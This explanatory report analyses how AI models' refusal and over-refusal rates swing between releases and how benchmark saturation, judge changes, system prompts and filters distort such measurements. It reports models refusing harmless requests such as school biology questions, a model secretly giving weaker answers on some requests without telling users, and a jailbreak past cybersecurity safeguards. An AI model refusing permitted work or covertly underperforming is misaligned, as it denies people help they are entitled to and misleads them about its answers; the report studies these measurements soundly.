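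The tracker also doesn't count responses that quietly replace or omit part of the text, which Dai and colleagues describe as increasingly common in newer models such as GPT-5. GPT-5's low rate may therefore partly reflect a change in how it declines requests.

The most striking change between releases was in GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image, which rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025, although the model's name stayed the same. GPT-5's rate did not rise. Each topic has only about ten pages, so GPT-4.1 went from refusing roughly two pages to roughly six. Some of this increase could be chance, because the tracker sends each page only once per round, and GPT-4.1 refused 173 of the 3,121 pages in some rounds but not others.

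The evidence for a change on abortion is stronger because Dai and colleagues repeated some of the prompts. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon after. The researchers then sent GPT-4.1 the page "Abortion" 100 times. It refused outright 88 times and avoided the task less openly the other 12. It also refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although the tracker had never recorded a refusal for that page. It never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers.

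Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals about abortion had probably increased, but had no earlier set of 100 runs to compare against. Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication that week, but OpenAI announced no policy change, so any link is speculative. The published results cover only July to September 2025, which is too short to show whether OpenAI later reversed either increase.

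### More willing to argue than in 2024

A simpler comparison covers a longer period. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, tested eight models on 64 lawful but controversial prompts, such as whether COVID-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory. In 24 prompts, they asked for the arguments for a position, and in 40 they asked for a Facebook post promoting one. Answers that contradicted the request counted as refusals. They had run a similar test on three of the developers in February 2024:

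| Developer | Arguments accepted, 2024 → 2025 | Posts accepted, 2024 → 2025 | All accepted, 2024 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% → 100% | 0% → 58% | 36% → 73% |
| Google | 70% → 100% | 33% → 85% | 46% → 91% |
| OpenAI | 100% → 100% | 56% → 68% | 71% → 80% |

All three became more willing to help, mostly with the Facebook posts. Judging by the totals, the mix of posts and arguments was similar in both years, so it does not explain the gains. The rises for Anthropic and Google are too large to be chance. OpenAI's 9-point rise could be, because the margin of error on so few prompts is at least ±15 points. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues had also expanded the set of prompts since 2024, and they sent each prompt only once.

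Tests at only two dates can't show a swing between them. Google's Gemini 1.5 became widely available between the tests, and OR-Bench found it far stricter than its predecessor. If it was also stricter on political subjects, Google's apparently steady progress includes a tightening followed by a larger loosening.

Models also don't always fulfill the requests they accept. The Future of Free Speech's *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025) describes a related Princeton study in which some models asked to oppose a view wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time.

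### The filters around Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and frontier AI development. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered most flagged requests instead. Companies using Fable 5 through the API got a refusal unless they had set up this fallback themselves.

Anthropic's own tests showed no general tightening. In tests without a system prompt, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. In the same tests, Fable 5 gave harmful help with about 3.1% of harmful requests, compared with 2.5% for Opus 4.8. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses in its chatbot, both models refused 0.49% of the harmless requests.

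A small independent test gave a very different result. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge, to both models at launch:

| Subject | Questions blocked for Fable 5 | Questions blocked for Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
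| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The filters blocked 36% of the questions overall and 72% of those in the first four subjects. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes.

Both results can be right. Anthropic drew its harmless requests from 16 areas of its usage policy, while half of the MMLU questions were in subjects close to those the new biology and chemistry filters cover. Anthropic also tested Fable 5 with fallback on, so a request that Opus 4.8 answered presumably did not count as refused, whereas a block in the MMLU test produced an error message.

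Other testers' results also varied by subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected several of them. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long assignments, and nearly all of the biology and cybersecurity questions from another firm, Vals AI. The MMLU questions on computer security had not been blocked, perhaps because they were about concepts rather than requests for working code.

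Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries, because it would otherwise have had to delay the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it, and the resulting August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. That figure comes from Anthropic's own testing across its products, and no independent test has repeated the MMLU questions since. Anthropic still sends requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model.

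In cybersecurity, by contrast, the pressure for a correction came from a government. The US government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June over a jailbreak that bypassed its cybersecurity safeguards, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic brought the model back on 1 July with the stricter filter, which also blocked some routine coding.

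SpeechMap tested the redeployed model on its contentious-speech prompts. Its *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* reports that early results changed on only "a small fraction of prompts". It gives no figures, but this suggests that the stricter cybersecurity filter had little effect on political speech.

One of the original restrictions would have been hard for any tracker to detect. When users asked for certain kinds of help with developing frontier AI, Fable 5 deliberately gave a weaker answer without telling them. Fortune reported that critics objected to the secrecy, although Anthropic expected the restriction to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced it with a visible fallback to another model. This change could have looked like a tightening on a refusal benchmark, even though users could now see the restriction and get a full answer from the other model.

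### Looser in biology, still broad in cybersecurity

Later releases suggest that Anthropic was narrowing its filters at different speeds. In July, Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, but let users search source code for vulnerabilities. In September, it allowed this in Fable 5.1 too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more blocking than Opus 5. Anthropic also widened the cybersecurity filter's safety margin because Fable 5.1 was more capable.

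Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company charges for requests blocked before any output if they concern biology, copying the model or frontier AI development, the categories where its false-positive rates were lowest as of September. It does not charge for such blocks in other categories, including cybersecurity, so by then the cybersecurity filter was probably the one that most often stopped harmless requests.

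The models inside the filters changed in different directions. When Anthropic tested cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious ones much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic's most capable models became slightly more lenient in general. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable answers to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

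### Complaints about Gemini

The evidence about Google's Gemini app is much weaker. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (The AI Downside, September 2026) reported a wave of complaints after an app update around 26 August. Users said the app had begun blocking ordinary fiction, and one said it had treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The release notes listed no change to the filters.

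The app's rating in Google's Play Store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. The drop is a sign of widespread dissatisfaction, but it doesn't measure how many harmless requests the app refused before or after the update. The AI Downside also cites a user who ran 26 tests and found that the filters blocked harmless writing while letting explicit images through. Without the same tests from before the update, these results can't show that Google had tightened anything.

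Marshall and colleagues measured a tightening on dangerous biology in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it came before the app update and concerned a different subject, so it can't confirm the complaints about fiction.

### Large swings or narrow filters?

Anthropic's swings in biology may have grown. Marshall and colleagues found a swing of roughly 10 points on harmless prompts around Opus 4.7. Fable 5 then blocked 72% of the MMLU questions in biology, chemistry and medicine, all of which Opus 4.8 had answered. Even allowing for the difference between the tests, the tightening was far larger than the loosening before it. The August update then reversed much of the tightening.

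Whether this sequence is evidence against shrinking swings depends partly on whether Fable 5 belongs in the same line of models. Anthropic introduced it as a more capable model alongside Opus, not as a replacement. Users of Anthropic's apps who asked Fable 5 a biology question usually still got an answer from Opus 4.8, the model that would have answered before. They lost access to the better model for biology, but the number of unanswered questions would change little. Companies without a fallback model got a refusal when a question was blocked.

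The effect on overall refusals was also much smaller than the effect on biology refusals. If 5% of someone's requests were about biology and related subjects, blocking 72% of those would raise that person's overall refusal rate by 3.6 points. A biology teacher's rate would rise far more. An average over all subjects could therefore show the swings shrinking while people in one field experienced the largest swing yet.

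Anthropic knew that the biology filter would block many harmless requests and planned to narrow it later, so the tightening was not the kind of miscalculation that damping is supposed to reduce. In the simple feedback model, Anthropic had temporarily moved its target because Fable 5 could give more dangerous help than earlier models. If each more capable model starts with a similarly broad filter, large swings could continue in a few subjects even if Anthropic gets better at correcting its mistakes.

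## Are the swings shrinking, or are the tests running out of room?

Leading models now make so few mistakes on XSTest, the first benchmark made for over-refusal, that even a large swing would barely show in their scores. A saturated test like this can make swings appear to shrink whether or not they are shrinking. On RefusalBench, a harder test, over-refusal in Claude Opus rose by 43 percentage points in one release and fell by about 20 in the next. But some hard tests make later models look better because their makers picked prompts that particular models had refused.

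### How saturation imitates damping

An over-refusal rate of 4% can't fall by more than 4 points. Suppose a developer moves its refusal threshold back and forth by one standard deviation. On a list of easy harmless prompts, where the threshold alternates between 2 and 3 standard deviations above the average prompt, over-refusal alternates between 2.3% and 0.1%, a swing of about 2 points. On a list whose prompts look 2 standard deviations more harmful, the same changes move over-refusal between 50% and 16%, a swing of 34 points.

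The small Llama models show the effect in real data. Al Hasan and Biswas found that over-refusal on XSTest fell by 5.6 points from Llama 2 to Llama 3 and by only 0.4 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, Cui and colleagues measured rates of 87.4%, 69.3% and 31.0% for models of the same sizes from those three generations, so over-refusal fell by 18 and then 38 points. Meta's progress seems to have almost stopped on XSTest but sped up on OR-Bench. These changes all go in one direction, but XSTest would make a swing look smaller in the same way.

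Saturation usually hides movement in only one direction. A model that refuses none of the harmless prompts on a test can't score as more lenient, but it could still become much stricter. A long run of near-perfect scores is therefore good evidence that a developer's models have not started refusing easy requests, but little evidence of how they handle requests nearer the boundary between harmless and harmful.

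### XSTest and HarmBench in HELM Safety

HELM Safety is a set of five tests that a Stanford group runs on many developers' models. On one of them, XSTest, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B grade each response, and the score is the average grade, with 1 being perfect (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, *HELM Safety*).

HELM combines XSTest's 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts into a single score, which can hide swings even without saturation. If a stricter model refuses ten more prompts of each kind, its score stays the same. Saturation limits how much the score can hide, however. A score of 0.97 is equivalent to 13 or 14 mistakes. The over-refusal rate would be 5.4% if they were all over-refusals and zero if they were all harmful answers. A steady 0.97 could therefore hide a swing in over-refusal of at most 5.4 points.

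The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk, collected HELM's scores for six developers' models in November 2025. They include HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons:

| Model | XSTest | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Grok 4 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
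| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.95 | 0.47 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 have the same XSTest score but very different HarmBench scores. Grok 4 failed at most about 7% of XSTest's harmful prompts, so those prompts are too easy to show how much more it helps with harmful requests than GPT-5 does.

Models also differed widely on HELM's version of AIR-BENCH, another test made up of risky prompts, with averages from 0.40 for Grok 4 to 0.93 for GPT-5 (Future of Life Institute, 2025). HELM Safety tests over-refusal only with XSTest, so it had the least room left on over-refusal.

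### What the "saturated" label means

The AIMS lab at Stanford keeps a database of 81 models' responses to HELM's tests. Its database pages *HarmBench*, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team* mark those three tests as saturated, and the lab gives the same label to XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues.

The lab does not define the label on its HarmBench and XSTest pages. It probably means that the best models have almost reached the maximum score. One of the 81 models got the same grade on every HarmBench prompt, presumably a perfect one. The label can't mean that all models score alike, since HarmBench scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98.

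Judging saturation separately for each model line makes more sense for measuring swings. HarmBench could still measure a large change in Grok, whether it became stricter or laxer. It could also measure GPT-5's successors becoming laxer, but if they became even stricter, their scores could change by at most 2 points.

HELM's results for OpenAI show how a test that is running out of room could make the swings appear to shrink. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.90 on HarmBench in 2024, GPT-4o scored 0.83 and GPT-5 later scored 0.98. OpenAI's models became laxer by 7 points and then stricter by 15, so the swings have not shrunk so far. But if the next model were stricter still, its score could rise by at most 2 points. The comparison is rough because it skips several releases and the test may have changed. HELM listed 321 HarmBench prompts in 2024, and the AIMS database has 400.

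The 7-point loosening also disappears on harder prompts. Kaiyom and colleagues repeated the test after adding to the requests strings of gibberish that an automated method had designed to get past safety training. GPT-4 Turbo then scored 0.60 and GPT-4o scored 0.62.

Anthropic's score fell from 0.98 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 to 0.92 for Sonnet 4.5. Ford and colleagues also found more harmful output from the later model. A leaderboard from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, measures both over-refusal and harmful compliance on harder prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 21% of 500 harmless prompts and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 5%, but the harm score on adversarial prompts rose from 13 to 24 out of 100. Claude Opus 4 refused only 2.5% of the harmless prompts, so this test too has little room left to show further loosening.

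HELM's data could support a better series. The AIMS lab has released the models' results on individual prompts, so researchers could separate XSTest's harmless prompts from its harmful ones and track each type of error from release to release. GPT-3.5-turbo would be a good place to start because HELM's first group of models included its June 2023, November 2023 and January 2024 snapshots. OR-Bench and SORRY-Bench give conflicting results for that period.

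### RefusalBench still has room for over-refusal

RefusalBench's 141 prompts come in 47 sets of three. Within each set, the protein-design task stays the same, but the protein comes from a human (benign), a dangerous germ (borderline), or a toxin or tightly controlled organism (dual-use). Another 15 prompts are requests for clearly dangerous help.

Nine models refused those 15 clearly dangerous prompts at least 95% of the time, so the prompts barely distinguish them. On the *RefusalBench* leaderboard, the same nine refused benign prompts at rates from 3% (Grok 4.20) to 91% (Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI).

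The benchmark also covers four successive versions of Claude Opus. The first three rows come from the *RefusalBench* paper and the last from the leaderboard, where two of the three judges were different:

| Version | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
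| Opus 4.8 | 57% | 93% | 100% |

This is the swing that Marshall and colleagues also observed, but they measured a rise of roughly 10 points on harmless prompts, and Anthropic then reversed most or all of it. On RefusalBench, the rise was four times as large and Anthropic reversed only about half. (The size of the reversal is uncertain, because with 47 benign prompts the margin of error could be as wide as ±19 points.)

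The harder prompts explain part of the difference, since rates near 50% move more than rates near zero. But if we convert the rates to standard deviations, the tightening was still about 1.2 on RefusalBench and roughly 0.4 on the other test. Anthropic had probably tightened its restrictions on protein design, RefusalBench's subject, more than on the rest of biology.

Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt in RefusalBench, so the benchmark could not have shown an improvement in 4.7. This weakens its conclusion that 4.7 was less discerning, which it based on a 65% fall in its measure of discernment with no improvement on dual-use prompts. If the true refusal rate on those prompts had risen from 99.8% to 99.997%, separation (d′) would have stayed the same and only the threshold would have moved. RefusalBench collected 235 dual-use responses per version, far too few to detect that difference.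 The evidence that 4.7 was less discerning therefore has to come from Marshall and colleagues, whose dangerous prompts left some room for refusals to increase.

DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro are at the opposite limit. They refused less than 2% of the prompts at every level of risk, so RefusalBench could show them becoming stricter but not more lenient. It did show the Chinese developer MiniMax's model becoming stricter. Between M2.7 and M3, refusals rose from 6% to 21% on benign prompts and from 14% to 29% on dual-use ones, again with a change of judges. The newer model was no better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

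BioSecBench-Refusal (Wintermute et al., 2026), a biology test for AI agents, leaves more room to measure changes in both over-refusal and harmful compliance. It includes 61 legitimate analyses and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused legitimate work at least as often as hazardous work.

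LatchBio, a biology software company, found a large improvement between versions of Grok 4.6 on its own biosecurity refusal benchmark. The benchmark score is a weighted sum of hazardous tasks refused and legitimate tasks completed, so it does not show which error shrank.

### When existing models choose the hard prompts

Test makers can avoid saturation by keeping only prompts that current models get wrong, but this biases comparisons with later models. Suppose a model and its successor each refuse 5% of a long list of harmless prompts, and the successor refuses 60% of the prompts that the first model refused. On a hard list made from the first model's refusals, the first model would have an over-refusal rate of 100% and its successor 60%. Over-refusal would seem to have fallen by 40 points, though the two models are equally cautious. The apparent drop is regression to the mean, because some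 of the first model's refusals were quirks of that model and its successor has different quirks.

OR-Bench's hard list is a milder case. In an appendix, Cui and colleagues explain that they kept prompts that at least three large models had refused. They name six: Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the January 2024 GPT-3.5-turbo, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. If this choice biased the results, those models should do worse on the hard list than their refusals on the full list of 80,000 would suggest:

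| Model | Helped choose? | Refused, full list | Refused, hard list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | No | 16.5% | 87.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | No | 14.9% | 91.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | Yes | 13.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 | No | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemma 7B | No | 4.9% | 26.3% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | Yes | 5.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | No | 2.4% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | Yes | 2.2% | 37.7% |

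Most of the results fit this explanation. Of the three Llama 2 models, the 70B refused the fewest prompts on the full list and the most on the hard list, and Cui and colleagues suspect this is because of how they built the hard list. The March version of GPT-3.5-turbo refused almost four times as many ordinary prompts as Claude 3 Opus, but far fewer hard ones.

The last two rows are an exception, because the June GPT-3.5-turbo did as badly as Llama 3 70B even though it wasn't used to choose the prompts. But its successor was used, and models from one developer may share many of the same quirks.

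The bias probably exaggerates the fall in over-refusal from 37.7% for Llama 3 70B to 3.0% for Llama 3.1 70B, because only the older of the two helped choose the prompts. Neither of the 8-billion-parameter models helped, and d′ rose by 0.7 between them, compared with 1.3 for the larger pair. Some of the improvement in discernment was therefore probably real, but perhaps only about half of the gain measured in the larger models.

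A hard list can also make swings seem to shrink when they haven't. It exaggerates the step from a model that helped choose the prompts to its successor, but not the steps after that. A model line whose real steps were all the same size would seem to make one big correction and then smaller ones.

Such a list can also miss new kinds of over-refusal. On RefusalBench, DeepSeek R1 tended to refuse different prompts from the Claude models, mostly requests to write biology scripts rather than to design proteins. A hard list built from Claude's refusals would have made R1 look almost free of over-refusal. It would do the same for any future Claude model that stopped refusing the prompts on the list but started refusing the ones R1 refuses.

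The full list of 80,000 avoids this bias but has little room left. Llama 3 70B, for example, refused only 2.2% of it.

### Partial remedies

Testers can prevent the selection bias by finalizing the prompts before they run any model. *RefusalBench* used set rules to generate its prompts from public protein databases and froze them before testing. It also withheld the text of the 15 clearly dangerous prompts and published only digital fingerprints, which let approved researchers confirm they have the right text. Keeping prompts hidden stops developers from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the prompts deserve a refusal. The 141 main prompts are public, so developers could train on them. Replacing them would mean running the old models again, which testers can't do once developers withdraw those models.

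Testing with prompts of graded difficulty helps because refusal rates on some of them will usually have room to change. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals rose by 43 points on benign prompts, 5 on borderline ones and 0 on dual-use ones. A test with only dual-use prompts would have shown no change.

The AIMS lab uses a more formal version of this idea, the Rasch model, which places models and prompts on one scale:

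probability of a correct response = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the prompt's difficulty. If θ falls from 4 to 3, the success rate drops from 98% to 95% on a prompt with b = 0, but from 62% to 38% on one with b = 3.5. Both drops reflect the same change in ability. To study swings, researchers would have to fit harmless and harmful prompts separately, since a stricter model does better on harmful prompts and worse on harmless ones. The method also gives no finite ability estimate for a model with a perfect score.

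Reporting d′ and c with intervals would at least show when a test is saturated. When Opus refused all the dual-use prompts, the 95% interval for its true refusal rate ran from 98.4% to 100%. If we treat the benign rates as exact, d′ could be anything above 2.6 for version 4.6 and anything above 1.4 for version 4.7. Those ranges overlap almost entirely, so RefusalBench can't show which version was better at telling dual-use prompts from benign ones, but it clearly shows that 4.7 refused more benign prompts.

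Converting rates to standard deviations doesn't make results from different lists match, however. GPT-3.5-turbo became more lenient in two steps, which measured 1.6 and then 0.4 standard deviations on OR-Bench's full list, but 0.5 and then 0.8 on its hard list.

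## Could the swings come from changes in the tests themselves?

Benchmark drift is a change in scores that comes from the prompts, the judge or the test conditions rather than from the model. It could account for swings of a few points, and occasionally much larger ones. When SpeechMap replaced its judge, several models' scores moved by 6 to 11 points although their responses had not changed. In another test, adding a system prompt raised a model's refusal rate on harmless prompts by about 55 points. Testers can detect most drift if they save the models' responses and keep retesting something that stays the same.

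### When SpeechMap changed its judge

In March 2026, SpeechMap switched the model that labels responses as complete, evasive or denials from GPT-4o to the cheaper Grok-4.1-fast. It had stored all 569,000 responses from its 269 models, so it could relabel the same text with the new judge. About 5% of the labels changed, but the overall share of complete responses fell by only 0.14 points, because about 11,200 responses lost the label "complete" and about 10,400 gained it.

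For some individual models, the changes did not cancel out:

| Model | Complete, GPT-4o as judge | Complete, Grok-4.1-fast as judge | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 53.7% | 64.3% | +10.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 54.4% | 59.2% | +4.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.5% | 74.6% | −8.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.1% | 20.8% | −6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.9% | 29.0% | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.5% | 50.7% | −3.8 |

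Suppose Anthropic had replaced Haiku 4.5 with a model that gave identical responses, and SpeechMap had used the new judge only for the replacement. The replacement would have seemed 6 points stricter. The difference would also have looked statistically significant, since SpeechMap has enough responses per model to detect a gap of about 3 points. A 6-point change between releases scored by different judges may therefore come entirely from the change of judge. If earlier releases had been getting more lenient, the apparent change would also look like a reversal.

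Correcting every score by the average shift of 0.14 points would not help, because that is far too little for Haiku and in the wrong direction for Phi-3-mini. The errors would not average out within a model line either, because Anthropic's models accounted for five of the ten largest falls and Microsoft's Phi models for four of the ten largest gains.

Rejudging the stored responses makes the results comparable over time again. SpeechMap ran its new judge on its whole archive and kept the old labels for comparison. At the new average of $0.66 per model, judging all 269 models costs less than $180.

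However, the steps may still depend on the choice of judge. Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.7 points higher than Phi-3-mini when GPT-4o was the judge, but 5.1 points lower when Grok-4.1-fast was. Both judges scored the same responses, so a reversal that appears with only one judge is weak evidence of a swing.

The small average shift may not be typical of other changes of judge, because SpeechMap chose the new judge partly to keep overall scores close to the old ones. Still, the switch moved no model's score by more than 10.6 points, so it can't explain the reversals of 17 points or more that SpeechMap recorded at xAI.

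### Newer judges and larger juries

A newer judge may be stricter or more lenient than its predecessor, and it is not necessarily better. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same research proposals to successive versions of several judges. Qwen 3.6 scored them more generously than Qwen 3.5, while GPT-5.5 scored them more harshly than GPT-5.4. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of them the same score, though it wrote a different explanation for each.

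The right fix depends on what has changed. If all the scores have moved by about the same amount, Zhang and Yang recommend adjusting for the difference. If the new judge ranks the proposals differently, testers must rescore the old ones, because no adjustment to the old scores can recover the new order. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score is useless for that task. SpeechMap's results look most like a change of order, since Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini swapped places.

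Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had a small Qwen judge repeatedly choose the better of two answers, then took a majority vote. Five votes raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it kept making the same errors. Juries of different models also gained less than they would have with independent errors.

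A jury's scores can therefore drift too. RefusalBench had replaced two of its three judges by the time it tested Claude Opus 4.8, which could account for some of the 20-point fall in over-refusal after version 4.7. Marshall and colleagues also found a fall using a different jury, so it is more certain that over-refusal fell than how much it fell.

### Harmful compliance depends more on the judge

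In their May 2026 audit, Al Hasan and Biswas used two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, as judges to label the same responses. Across models and benchmarks, the over-refusal rates from the two judges correlated at 0.990, but the harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. The judges disagreed mostly about responses that gave indirect help or began with a warning.

With the Llama judge, Llama 3.1 8B's over-refusal rate on ToxiGen is 8.61% and its harmful compliance rate is 0.11%. With the Qwen judge, the rates are 8.71% and 1.12%. The one-point gap in harmful compliance has a large effect on the signal detection measures because both rates are so close to zero. If every reply without unsafe content counts as a refusal of a harmful prompt, the refusal threshold (c) is about −0.85 with the Llama judge and −0.46 with the Qwen judge. That difference of about 0.39 is larger than the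 0.27 change between the two DeepSeek generations on AgentAbstain.

It is not clear which judge was more accurate. One of the researchers reviewed 50 XSTest responses, described as disagreements between the judges, and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. Those counts total 88, so if they refer to the same labels, the judges must have agreed with each other on at least 38 of the 50 responses. At most 12 were real disagreements, which is too few to show which judge was better.

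Changing the judge therefore threatens a series on harmful compliance more than one on over-refusal. But over-refusal is easy to judge only when models refuse openly. SpeechMap found evasive responses the hardest to classify, and they could become a bigger problem as developers replace flat refusals with other kinds of reply.

### A judge that stays the same can still drift

Even when a keyword rule for counting refusals stays the same, its count can shift because models change their wording. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) applied such a rule to 120 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and at first found 71 refusals, or 59%. The rule looked for "can't" with a straight apostrophe and missed 20 responses that used a curly one. Correcting this raised the count to 91, or 76%. A new release that differed only in its apostrophes could therefore have seemed to refuse 17 percentage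 points less often.

Language models used as judges have a similar weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's responses become less accurate on another's, partly because the models write differently. Researchers can detect this by having people label a sample of responses from every new release, including some that the judge counted as answers. Kashif and colleagues also recommend a separate label for responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer, since counting them as either refusals or answers can hide a change in style.

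### System prompts and filters

When Cui and colleagues added their safety-focused system prompt, the January 2024 GPT-3.5-turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on OR-Bench's harmful prompts and about 55 points on the harmless ones. Mistral Large's refusal rate rose by about 20 points on the harmful prompts and about 10 points on the harmless ones.

Adding these increases to GPT-3.5-turbo's original rates gives refusal rates of about 97% for harmful prompts and 68% for harmless ones. The threshold falls from about +0.4 to −1.2, while separation (d′) stays at about 1.4. The system prompt moved the threshold further than OpenAI had moved it between the March 2023 and January 2024 snapshots, and in the opposite direction. Anyone who tested the 2023 snapshots without a system prompt and the 2024 one with it would have concluded that the model had become stricter, when OpenAI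 had made it more lenient.

Because the effect varied so much between models, testers can't use one model's result to correct another's. If they change the system prompt partway through a series, they need to rerun the earlier models with the new prompt.

The same problem arises when one result comes from a bare model and the next from a service. A bare model is the trained model alone, while a service adds the developer's other components, such as a system prompt, filters and a fallback model for blocked requests. Tests of bare models show the effects of changes in training, and tests of services show what users experience. A good series uses only one of these two kinds of test.

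Researchers can download an open model's parameters and run it without a system prompt. They can't be sure of doing this with a commercial model, because the developer may insert a system prompt when they leave it blank. xAI did this with grok-4-fast, and the model's SpeechMap score jumped after xAI revised the prompt. The jump reflected a real change for users, but not a change in the model's training.

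A filter can be easier to spot if it returns an error code instead of a written reply. Testers who record these codes can report the filter's refusals separately from the model's, as some did for Claude Opus 5.

### Revised, missing and leaked prompts

Cui and colleagues plan to keep updating OR-Bench so that developers can't tune their models to a fixed set of prompts. But each update can make new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. The surest way to avoid this problem is to compare models only on the prompts that appear in both versions, which is easy if the testers have saved each response.

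Published percentages sometimes allow a rougher check. OR-Bench's self-harm category seems to have shrunk from 69 hard prompts to 63 between its tests of the original GPT-4o and the August 2024 version. Judging by the refusal rates, the original refused 9 prompts and the August version refused 13. If the revision only removed prompts, the August version must have refused at least four that the original had answered, so the removals can't explain the whole increase.

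Averages across benchmarks can change in a similar way when a score is missing. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) warns about this because its own program averages whichever scores are present. If a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of the prompts on two benchmarks and 35% on a third, the average is 15%, but it drops to 5% if the third score is missing.

Test prompts can also leak into a model's training data. A model that had learned the right responses to XSTest's public prompts would make few mistakes on them, even if its behaviour on other prompts changed a lot. Its swings would seem to have stopped, as they do on a saturated test.

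It is unclear whether this has happened with any refusal benchmark. Researchers who train their own models can check for it. *HARC* (2026), which describes a safety training method, reports that one of its training datasets shares no prompts with XSTest, and that another covers the same topics as some of the paper's attack tests but repeats none of their prompts exactly. Outsiders can't run this check on a commercial model if its training data is secret, but they can write new prompts of the same kinds and see whether the model makes many more errors on them than on the public ones.

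### Retired and unreleased models

Developers also retire old models, but sometimes the old names still work. xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* lists Grok 3, Grok 4, grok-4-fast and Grok-4.1-fast among the models it was withdrawing. After that date, requests for any of these would go to Grok 4.3 without an error. A researcher who then tried to repeat the Grok series would be testing Grok 4.3 several times, at one of two levels of reasoning effort, and most of the earlier swings would disappear. The researcher might notice from the bill, because xAI charges Grok 4.3's prices for redirected requests.

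The retirement also affected SpeechMap's new judge. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes SpeechMap's author complaining that xAI had given less than two weeks' notice. xAI's email had warned that requests to the old models would stop working, which SpeechMap's author would have noticed. Because the requests were redirected instead, SpeechMap's program could have kept labelling responses with a judge that nobody had checked.

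Testers can keep a copy of an open judge indefinitely. SpeechMap preferred a commercial one because it found hosting services for open models unreliable and small classifiers poor at edge cases. But SORRY-Bench's small Mistral judge did about as well as GPT-4o, so a good open judge seems feasible.

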